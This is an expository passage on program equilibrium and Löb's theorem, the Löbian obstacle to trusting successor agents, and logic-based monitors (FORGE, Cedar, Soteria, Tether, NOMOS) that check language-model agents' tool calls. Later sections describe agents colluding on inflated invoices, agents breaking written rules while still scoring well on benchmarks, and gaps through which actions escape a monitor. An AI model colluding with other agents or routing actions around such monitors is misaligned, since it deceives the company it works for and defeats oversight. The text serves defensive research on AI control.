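Since A and B have proofs, each agent finds the proof it needs and cooperates. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The two programs can be written in different languages, and can even use different proof systems if the systems have enough in common.

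The proof of Löb's theorem shows how the agents avoid an infinite regress. It uses a self-referential sentence ψ, "if this sentence has a proof, then p", where p is the statement that both agents cooperate.

- Suppose ψ has a proof. Then □ψ → p has one too, because that is what ψ says. □ψ also has a proof, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that Peano arithmetic can reproduce. Together these give a proof of p, so p is true by the assumption □p → p.
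- Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → p, which is ψ.
- Having proved ψ, it can also prove □ψ, and p follows.

### Computing the outcome

For some commitments of this kind, a program can always compute the outcome. Provability logic, or GL (for Gödel and Löb), is propositional logic with the operator □ and Löb's theorem as an axiom, □(□p → p) → □p. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that GL proves a formula exactly when Peano arithmetic proves it however its letters are replaced with arithmetical sentences. Deciding whether GL proves a formula is always possible, and the problem is PSPACE-complete.

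Barasz and colleagues call an agent modal if its decision is a Boolean combination of statements about what is provable. These statements may concern how its opponent acts towards it or towards simpler modal agents. FairBot is modal, but the agent that compares programs letter by letter isn't, because it can treat two opponents differently even if they provably always act alike.

PrudentBot is a modal agent that corrects what Barasz and colleagues see as a weakness of FairBot. FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it would gain 3 instead of 2 by defecting. PrudentBot cooperates only if both of these hold:

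- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, which says that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

A program determines what two PrudentBots do by evaluating the relevant sentences at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. The connectives work as usual, and □p is true at a level if p is true at all lower levels. There are no levels below 0, so every sentence that begins with □ is true at level 0, even □⊥. (Level 0 represents models of arithmetic in which one of the extra "numbers" encodes a proof of a contradiction. These models exist because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.) Peano arithmetic proves a sentence of this kind if it is true at every level, and PA+1 proves it if it is true at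 every level from 1 up. The sentence is actually true if it is true from some level onwards.

Let D mean that PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot. This would require a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and that claim is a contradiction, so D is equivalent to □⊥. Let P mean that PrudentBot cooperates with its copy. By PrudentBot's definition, P is equivalent to □P ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬D).

| Sentence | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
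|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| D | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ → ¬D | true | true | true |
| P | true | true | true |

P is true at every level, so the two PrudentBots cooperate. If PrudentBot used ordinary Peano arithmetic for both tests, P would instead be equivalent to □P ∧ □¬D. Since ¬D is false at level 0, P would then be false from level 1 up, and the two agents would defect. Peano arithmetic can't prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, because it can't prove its own consistency.

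The same method shows that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. The sentence saying that PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot is true at levels 0 and 1 but false from level 2 up, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. The calculation always ends quickly because a sentence that begins with □ can change only from true to false from one level to the next. Once two neighbouring levels agree on all such sentences, every later level agrees too, so the calculation needs at most one more level than there are such sentences. GL cannot express commitments that quantify over all agents, such as "cooperate with any program that provably nobody can exploit". Valery Vardanyan proved in the 1980s that provability logic with quantifiers isn't even semi-decidable.

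PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent that checks only how its opponent behaves towards it can't both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, because once FairBot provably cooperates with the agent, the agent can't distinguish the two opponents.

A company may not want this improvement. Barasz and colleagues defend it with the example of a cold virus, which could mutate into something worse but doesn't, and nobody thinks they should repay the virus by spreading it. But a supplier that ships to everyone differs from a virus, because a company that refused to pay it would soon get a bad reputation. FairBot seems the better choice for ordinary trade.

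### Proofs of limited length

The main objection to these results is that neither agent can exist. FairBot would have to search through infinitely many proofs before it could defect against DefectBot. A real agent has to stop searching at some point, and the proof that both agents cooperate might be too long for it to find.

Critch's reply is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let □ₙp mean that p has a proof of at most n symbols, and let p(k) be a sentence about a number k. Suppose the proof system proves, for all k at once, that □ₙp(k) → p(k), where n = f(k) grows with k. If f grows fast enough, then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, and the system proves this.

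How fast f must grow depends on E(n), the number of symbols the system needs to prove that a given proof of n symbols exists. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of E(c log k). The logarithm appears because one proof of fixed length covers all values of k, and applying it to a particular value adds only the symbols needed to write that value in binary. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed system, in which case f only has to grow faster than log k.

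A FairBot that searches proofs of up to k symbols has f(k) = k, which is more than enough. So two such FairBots cooperate if k is large enough, and defect if k is too small for any proof to fit. Critch extends this result to pairs of different programs that each cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will cooperate. The extension requires each program to allow longer proofs for longer opponents.

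*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to assume anything about E by proving that, for one specific system based on Peano arithmetic, E(n) is at most a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs far shorter than k. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, confirmed the result, so nobody has to trust the language-model agents that wrote most of the proof's 159,000 lines.

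Nobody has calculated how large k must be, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem. An explicit polynomial bound would show what resources are sufficient, rather than only that the result is possible. Trying every text of up to k symbols would take time exponential in k. But Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that the result doesn't depend on the order of the search, so if both agents try the right proof first, they finish almost immediately. A supplier could therefore send the proof along with its program, much as a SAT solver supplies a certificate with its answer.

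### When trusting agents defect

Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". They compare it with CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs with a large enough k defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If k is very small, they find no proof and cooperate, so giving them more time to reason can end their cooperation. This is another reason for the purchasing agent to wait for a proof before paying.

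Conditional commitments can also behave in ways their designers don't expect. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, so will the other", and it cooperates with its copies and with DUPOC. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". Duclaux and colleagues prove that DIMCID defects against every program once k is large enough, although Critch and colleagues say in an exercise that it cooperates with CooperateBot. The conditional is true whenever DIMCID defects, because its condition is then false. A proof that DIMCID defects is therefore nearly a proof of the conditional, and a proof of the conditional makes it defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that DIMCID defects. If a company wrote "don't pay if paying would make the supplier default" in this way, its agent would never pay.

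Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for their own proof system, which they designed so that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap turns each of the two programs into the other, so they must act in opposite ways. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. The argument depends on this symmetry, and the outcome could differ in a proof system without it.

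The limit on proof length causes more trouble for PrudentBot, which may have to prove that its opponent's search fails in order to show that the opponent defects against DefectBot. This proof can be longer than the search limit, which complicates the expectation of Barasz and colleagues that all their theorems would hold for bounded agents with suitable parameters. Duclaux and colleagues studied a PrudentBot that uses the same limit k for both tests. For large k, it cooperates with its copy if a short enough proof exists and defects if none does. Finding such a proof would settle an open question about how short a system's proof that it has no short contradiction can be. Raising the limit for the DefectBot test seems the natural repair, since whenever a particular bounded search fails, a long enough proof can confirm it.

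### Is the program on display the one that runs?

All these results assume that each agent reads the program that the other will run. A dishonest supplier could display DUPOC and run DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both sides can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the stable outcomes in which neither side randomises are the same as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both sides defect. The company would therefore need independent assurance about which program is running. Many suppliers would also refuse to disclose their programs at all.

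A company may also not want its agent to cooperate with every other agent. The purchasing agent and a supplier's agent could approve inflated invoices together, each once it has proof that the other will do the same. Levine warns of such collusion, as do Duclaux and colleagues. In experiments with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation generally increased as the programs learned more about each other. Letting two agents read each other's code could therefore help them deceive the people they work for.

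Agents can also run each other's programs instead of relying on proofs. If each copied what the other did in the simulation, they would simulate each other forever. To prevent this, each can cooperate without running the simulation with some small probability. At 5%, a chain of simulations has about 20 steps on average. Levine reports that supporters of this method consider it more robust than arguments based on Löb's theorem. The method also works when neither agent can prove anything useful about the other's program, though an agent still has to run the program its opponent really uses.

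### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem helps two FairBots cooperate, but it obstructs an agent that wants to replace itself. Suppose the purchasing agent considers installing a more capable version, which may take actions that the current version can't foresee. Both versions take an action only if Peano arithmetic proves that it is safe. The current version would like to prove the following for every action a:

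- If the new version takes action a, then Peano arithmetic proves that a is safe.
- If Peano arithmetic proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
- Therefore, if the new version takes action a, then a is safe.

Peano arithmetic can prove from the new version's program that the new version acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe. The current version must also prove that any action with such a proof is safe. This claim has the form □p → p, where □p means that p is provable in Peano arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove it only for actions that it can already prove safe, so the current version would have to check the new version's actions one by one, including those it can't foresee. A stronger theory has the same problem with its own proofs. If it proved □p → p for every p, with □ now meaning provability in that theory, it would prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem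 it would be inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Their "tiling" agents approve successors very similar to themselves, which do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

The current version can avoid this obstacle by reasoning in a stronger theory than its successor. For example, an agent can trust a successor that uses only Peano arithmetic if its own theory is Peano arithmetic plus □p → p for every sentence p, where □p means that p is provable in Peano arithmetic. But each version must then use a weaker theory than the one before, so an agent that starts ten such extensions above Peano arithmetic reaches Peano arithmetic after ten replacements.

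The company can also require the current version to prove only that the new version takes only actions that Peano arithmetic proves safe. Peano arithmetic can prove this because the new version's program works that way. The company already trusts Peano arithmetic, so it can conclude that those actions are safe. But no later version may then switch to a better proof system. The obstacle need not arise for the approval rule. If the new version's only payment routine checks for a signature, the current version can prove that the rule holds without assuming anything about the reliability of proofs.

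Other researchers have replaced proof with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities if it is allowed to be very slightly unsure of their exact values. They proved that such probabilities exist but gave no program for computing them. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he didn't show that such agents would approve similar successors. The paper sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

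*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) weakens the requirement further, so that an agent need only trust its successor approximately and for a limited period. A system then doesn't have to prove its own reliability, but small risks add up over many replacements. If each replacement carries an independent 1% risk of losing the approval rule, the rule has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 replacements.

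## How are written rules for language-model agents checked by logic?

Companies usually give an agent its rules as pages of ordinary English in the language model's prompt, but nothing forces the model to follow them. Several research groups therefore translate the rules into logic and put a separate program, a monitor, between the agent and its tools. The purchasing agent then can't call the bank itself. It proposes a call, such as paying invoice 8, and the monitor allows or blocks it.

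Someone translates the policy into formal rules once. Each time the agent proposes a call, the monitor turns it and the relevant records into facts and derives a verdict from these and the rules. In this example, invoice 8 is large and only Dan, who has no authority, has signed it. The monitor finds no approval, blocks the payment and returns the reason to the agent, so that the agent can ask a manager to sign.

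In this design, a monitor enforces the approval rule by blocking every call that would break it. The verifier therefore no longer has to assume that the agent follows the rule, or prove it from a description of the agent. The monitor only has to evaluate fixed rules on a finite set of facts. It doesn't need to predict what the language model will do, so there is no need to verify a neural network.

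### Datalog rules about past events

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a monitor called FORGE, whose policies are Datalog programs with stratified negation. The rules derive allow(a) or deny(a) for a proposed action a. FORGE blocks the action if it derives deny(a), even if it also derives allow(a). If it derives only allow(a), the action goes ahead. If it derives neither, FORGE applies a default that the company has chosen. The purchasing policy could be:

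- (pays(a, i) ∧ paidTo(i, s) ∧ listed(s)) → allow(a)
- (pays(a, i) ∧ large(i) ∧ not approved(i)) → deny(a)

If the default is to block, the agent can pay only listed suppliers, and it can pay a large invoice only with an approval.

FORGE also records every message, tool call and tool result, along with the earlier events that each may depend on. Rules can follow these dependencies through any number of steps, as the delegation rules followed chains of authority. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' case studies, a programming agent may publish its code only if a security scan has passed and that scan depends on every recent edit, so a scan run before any of those edits doesn't count. A similar rule for the purchasing agent would require the manager to sign after the last change to the invoice.

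Another of their rules adds up the sizes of all unscanned edits and blocks further editing once the total exceeds 1,000 lines. The company could add up invoices in the same way to catch a large one that someone has split into five.

Recorded dependencies can make a policy too strict. A language model's output may depend on anything in its context, so FORGE links each output to all the messages the model has seen. Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on simulated office, travel and banking tasks. One blocked important actions whenever the context contained untrusted text, and the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.7% without a monitor. The other checked the source of individual details of an action, such as the recipient of a payment, and the agent completed 62.5%.

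### Does every verdict arrive?

Evaluating a Datalog policy with stratified negation always ends with a unique answer, because the rules can't create new constants. In Palumbo and colleagues' measurements, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

FORGE also lets rules call foreign functions, which are ordinary programs that process text, look up data or run a classifier. Palumbo and colleagues claim termination for Datalog with stratified negation, but this claim doesn't automatically extend to rules that call foreign functions. A foreign function might run forever, and even one that always halts can prevent termination if it returns new values. For example, with a function that adds 1, the rule count(n) → count(n + 1) derives new numbers without end, and rules of this kind can simulate a two-counter machine. Evaluation still terminates if every function halts and returns only yes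 or no, because the functions then introduce no new values.

FORGE's function llm_check asks a language model a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a reply about someone's availability reveals why they are busy. The check will still produce a verdict if the company limits the length of the model's answer, but the verdict may no longer be unique, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Palumbo and colleagues call such checks "inherently probabilistic" and say that the checks' error rates against an adversary are unknown. A company should therefore use an exact rule instead wherever one is available, such as checking its records to see whether a manager has signed an invoice.

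Palumbo and colleagues also suggest analysing policies before deployment, for example to find contradictory or redundant rules. They acknowledge that these analyses are not always complete for recursive policies. Better software can't make them complete for every recursive policy, because containment between recursive Datalog programs is undecidable.

### Does the monitor help agents finish their tasks?

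Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. They ran all 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times with FORGE and four times without it, using each of three language models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). The agents had the written policy in their prompts in both conditions.

| Domain | Success without FORGE | Success with FORGE | All four trials succeed without FORGE | All four trials succeed with FORGE |
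|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 74.7% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail | 86.3% | 87.4% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

These figures measure task success rather than compliance. The benchmark mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state, so an agent can break a rule and still get full marks. In 17 of the retail trials without FORGE, agents looked up product information before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials got full marks.

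The effect of FORGE also varied between language models. In the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The overall improvement came from the 33 combinations of an airline task and a language model in which FORGE blocked at least one action. Their success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while the rate for the other 117 combinations was 84.8% with and without FORGE. This fits the explanation that blocking a mistake gives the agent a chance to correct it.

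Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) write in *NOMOS* that FORGE first circulated as PCAS, with a success rate that rose from 58% to 98% on six selected τ²-bench tasks. The full benchmark results are a better guide to what a company could expect.

Palumbo and colleagues also measured compliance directly, in a test where a group of agents assessing drug safety had to get approval before querying a government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none, because each blocked agent requested approval and tried again. The agents reached the right conclusion in all 15 trials in both conditions, though the trials took about 13% longer with FORGE.

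### Comparing two policies exactly

When companies amend their policies, they need to know which decisions will change. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) designed Cedar, a policy language for which a program can always answer this question. A request succeeds if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. A policy's conditions can compare numbers, read attributes such as an invoice's amount, and test whether someone belongs to a group. They can't contain general loops, and they can multiply a number only by a constant.

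Suppose a policy permits a payment if the amount is at most €10,000 or a manager has signed, and someone changes "at most" to "less than". Cedar's compiler turns both versions into formulas about an arbitrary request and arbitrary records, and an SMT solver looks for a request that only one version permits. Here it finds an unsigned payment of exactly €10,000. If it found nothing, the two versions would agree on every request and all records of the declared types. Such checks took 75.1 milliseconds on average for the example policies that Cutler and colleagues tried.

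This encoding has been proved sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that the policies are equivalent whenever the solver finds no difference between them. Completeness means that every difference the solver finds could occur in a real set of records. The encoding is decidable because its formulas use only theories that have decision procedures.

Groups made this difficult because they can contain other groups. A member of an inner group must also count as a member of the outer one, and no group may contain itself. Without these requirements, a solver could report a false difference that depends on team A belonging to team B and team B belonging to team A. But stating them for all groups requires quantifiers, which may cause the solver to run out of time or return "unknown".

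A Cedar policy can refer to only finitely many people and groups, so Cutler and colleagues avoid the quantifiers by having the compiler state the requirements for just these. If the solver finds values that satisfy the requirements, the rest of the records can always be filled in properly, because the policy doesn't refer to them.

In 2024 this proof was on paper, and Cutler and colleagues were still checking it in Lean. They had already used Lean to prove simpler properties, such as that a "forbid" always overrides a "permit". They used Rust to write the program that answers requests, and compared it with the Lean version on many random inputs. The testing found nearly two dozen bugs.

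Cedar can express less than FORGE's Datalog, but it can still represent the chain of delegation from Ana to Cleo if the company stores each person's delegates as a group inside the group from which that person gets their authority. Cedar evaluates each request using only that request and the records that come with it, so it has no history of events from which to work out whether the signature came after the last change to the invoice. Another program would have to work this out and supply the answer as an attribute. Cedar's comparison of two policies would still be exact, but it wouldn't show whether that program is correct.

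### Proving things before the agent acts

A monitor can leave an agent stuck. If it blocks a payment halfway through a task, the agent may already have taken steps that it can't undo. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, therefore have a language model write a plan first, and a program verifier called Dafny checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a small program made up of tool calls and the conditions for choosing between branches. Dafny tries to prove that:

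- every tool call satisfies that tool's requirements,
- the plan can't get stuck, and
- every possible run of the plan obeys the policy.

One of their airline rules requires the agent to check, before cancelling any reservation, that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. Their example plan looks up the reservation, calculates the time since booking, and cancels if that is within 24 hours. Dafny rejects this plan because it omits the required check. Dafny would reject a purchasing plan for the same reason if some branch paid a large invoice without first looking up the signature.

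To prove such properties, Soteria adds a log to the plan. The log records the order, inputs and result of each call, and which earlier results each value came from. The policy then becomes a statement about the log that must hold at the end of every branch.

The proof covers the plan, but the language model that carries out the plan may depart from it. The planner may also run out of attempts before Dafny has proved everything, in which case the agent works from a partly verified plan. Soteria therefore has a monitor, which checks each call against the same rules using the actual results so far. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent can see from the plan which steps remain. The monitor also checks what each tool returns, because the proof assumes that the tools behave as described.

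A monitor can stop a forbidden payment, but it can't make the agent take a required step later, such as paying after a delivery. Dafny can prove that every branch of a plan includes that step, but this guarantees the step only if the agent follows the plan.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. The agents never violated the formal rules, while the best alternative reached at most 93% conformance. This is expected, since the monitor blocks any call that breaks the rules used to measure conformance. Task completion is more informative. With Soteria, the agents completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative, which suggests that having a plan makes it easier to recover from a blocked call.

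*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to prove properties of the policy itself. For example, it can prove that no sequence of actions the policy permits will access the network after reading a sensitive file. The proof doesn't depend on any particular plan or task.

Tether determines what a command does at run time, because the text of a script may not show which files it will change or which messages it will send. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back outgoing requests, and translates the observed operations into a short list of abstract actions such as "read" and "copy". The changes become permanent only if the policy permits these actions. If the purchasing agent ran a script that contacted the bank, Tether would hold the payment request until the monitor had finished checking the script's actions against the policy. Sistla and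 colleagues tested the translation from observed operations to abstract actions with randomly generated inputs, but the Lean proofs assume it is correct.

| System | What it can establish before the agent acts | What it does while the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE | some contradictions and redundancies among the rules | applies the rules to each action and its history |
| Cedar | whether two policies ever give different answers | applies the policies to each request |
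| Soteria | that a plan obeys the policy | checks each call, in case the agent leaves the plan |
| Tether | that the policy guarantees a property for all sequences of actions | works out what each command does and applies the policy |

### Errors in translation

All these systems enforce the formal rules exactly, including any mistakes in them. In FORGE, Soteria and other recent systems, a language model drafts rules from the written policy, and people or other programs then check the draft. Palumbo et al. look for requirements that no rule covers and rules that no requirement justifies. He et al. go through the policy clause by clause and write any missing rules by hand.

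Yu and colleagues, who work at a company called Corners, measured what goes wrong in such drafts. Their preprint describes NOMOS, a program that turns a written policy into rules that block certain tools until or while some condition holds. A language model reads the policy five times and proposes rules, choosing the conditions from a fixed list. NOMOS then checks each proposal against the descriptions of the tools. For the two τ²-bench policies, the results were:

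| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected | 27 | 3 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

Only 10 of the 79 airline rules and 5 of the 53 retail rules remained, but most of the others were duplicates from the repeated readings. The number of defective rules is a better measure of the drafts' quality. NOMOS found defects in 29 of the airline proposals (37%) and 7 of the retail proposals (13%), and it could repair some of them. Some defective rules depended on information that the tool doesn't take as input, and others required the customer's confirmation just to look something up.

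The worst defect came from a retail clause that requires the agent to verify the customer's identity at the start of a conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two tools that verify identity, so the agent could never have helped anyone. A consistency check would not have caught this, because an agent that does nothing satisfies the rule. NOMOS detects rules that block a tool needed to meet their own condition, and exempts that tool from the rule.

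But it checks each rule separately, and Yu and colleagues point out that two rules can still block each other. In the purchasing example, the tool for listing a supplier might require a signed contract, while the tool for signing contracts might require a listed supplier. A verifier can detect such loops with definite clauses. For each tool, it uses an atom stating that the agent can use the tool, and writes a clause for each way of satisfying the tool's condition. If conditions stay satisfied once met, the bottom-up procedure derives exactly the atoms for tools the agent can ever use, so in this example it would derive neither tool's atom.

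Another mistake passed all the checks. A telephone company's policy told the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The language model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rules to recorded conversations in which an agent had completed its task without a monitor. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. The mistake is the same kind as writing listed → pay for "pay only listed suppliers", and no check of the rule's form can reveal it.

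A language model may also leave rules out. Yu and colleagues cite results from AgentSpec, another system that enforces rules on agents. In those results, rules that a language model wrote for robots and similar agents had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so they were usually right when they applied but missed nearly three in ten of the cases they should have caught.

The Datalog policy in FORGE's test on τ²-bench also omits a rule found in both written policies, which allow only one tool call at a time. In the airline trials, agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of tool-using turns without FORGE and 34.0% with it. In those turns with FORGE, the agent broke the written policy even though FORGE enforced the formal one.

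### How much do violations fall?

Yu and colleagues also measured how often an agent broke the rules with and without NOMOS. The agent used Gemma 4, an open language model with 26 billion parameters. They counted only calls that change data and used a separate set of handwritten rules to decide which calls were violations.

| Domain | Violations without NOMOS | Violations with NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
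| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353 calls) | 2.6% (3 of 116 calls) |
| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611 calls) | 6.9% (40 of 582 calls) |

In the airline tasks, the agent made only a third as many changes with NOMOS, so part of the improvement comes from doing less. Its success rate still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although with only 50 tasks this could be chance. In the retail tasks, it made almost as many changes as before, and its success rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which could also be chance.

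The violation rates depend on which clauses someone has formalised. The handwritten rules covered 16 airline clauses and at first nine retail clauses. When an audit found violations that the rules had missed, Yu and colleagues added two retail clauses, and the measured rate with NOMOS rose from 3.3% to 6.9% for the same agent. NOMOS had no rules for those two clauses, which accounted for 21 of the 40 remaining violations.

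The violation rates also depend on how one reads the policy. It requires the customer to confirm each change, but it is unclear whether one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announces together. Yu and colleagues assumed that it can't. If it can, the airline violation rate without NOMOS is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. Palumbo and colleagues chose a much more lenient reading for FORGE's airline policy, in which an earlier confirmation counts even if it concerned a different reservation. A monitor can apply any of these readings exactly, but the company has to choose one. For large payments, the company would presumably want a separate signature for each invoice.

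### What a passed check assumes

When the monitor permits a payment, the payment is guaranteed to comply with the company's policy only if the formal rules translate that policy faithfully and the facts it uses are true. To conclude that the agent makes no improper payments, the company must also know that every payment goes through the monitor. Palumbo and colleagues state all three conditions for FORGE.

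The facts need as much care as the rules. NOMOS takes them only from tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't pass the check by claiming that a manager has approved a payment. But if a fraudulent supplier is on the approved list, the monitor will let the agent pay it. Facts can also change after the check, so the company still needs to lock the signature before the monitor reads it, as in the four-state example.

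As with the closed-world assumption, a missing record of approval only blocks a legitimate payment, but a missing fraud report lets a fraudulent one through. Yu and colleagues' compiler therefore gives priority to rules that let the agent act only once a condition holds, at least for confirmations and authorisations.

Whether the monitor sees every action depends on how the company connects it to the agent. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several common agent frameworks and requests made through two widely used web libraries, but not network connections that the agent's code opens in other ways. In the office and banking tests, it also didn't check the agent's final written answer, where most of the remaining failures occurred. A purchasing agent could cause similar trouble by promising a supplier in an email that the company will pay.

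The company can make the monitor much harder to bypass by keeping the bank account's password from the agent. FORGE can add such credentials to a request after approving it. If nothing else has the password, the agent has no other way to pay from that account, whatever code it runs.
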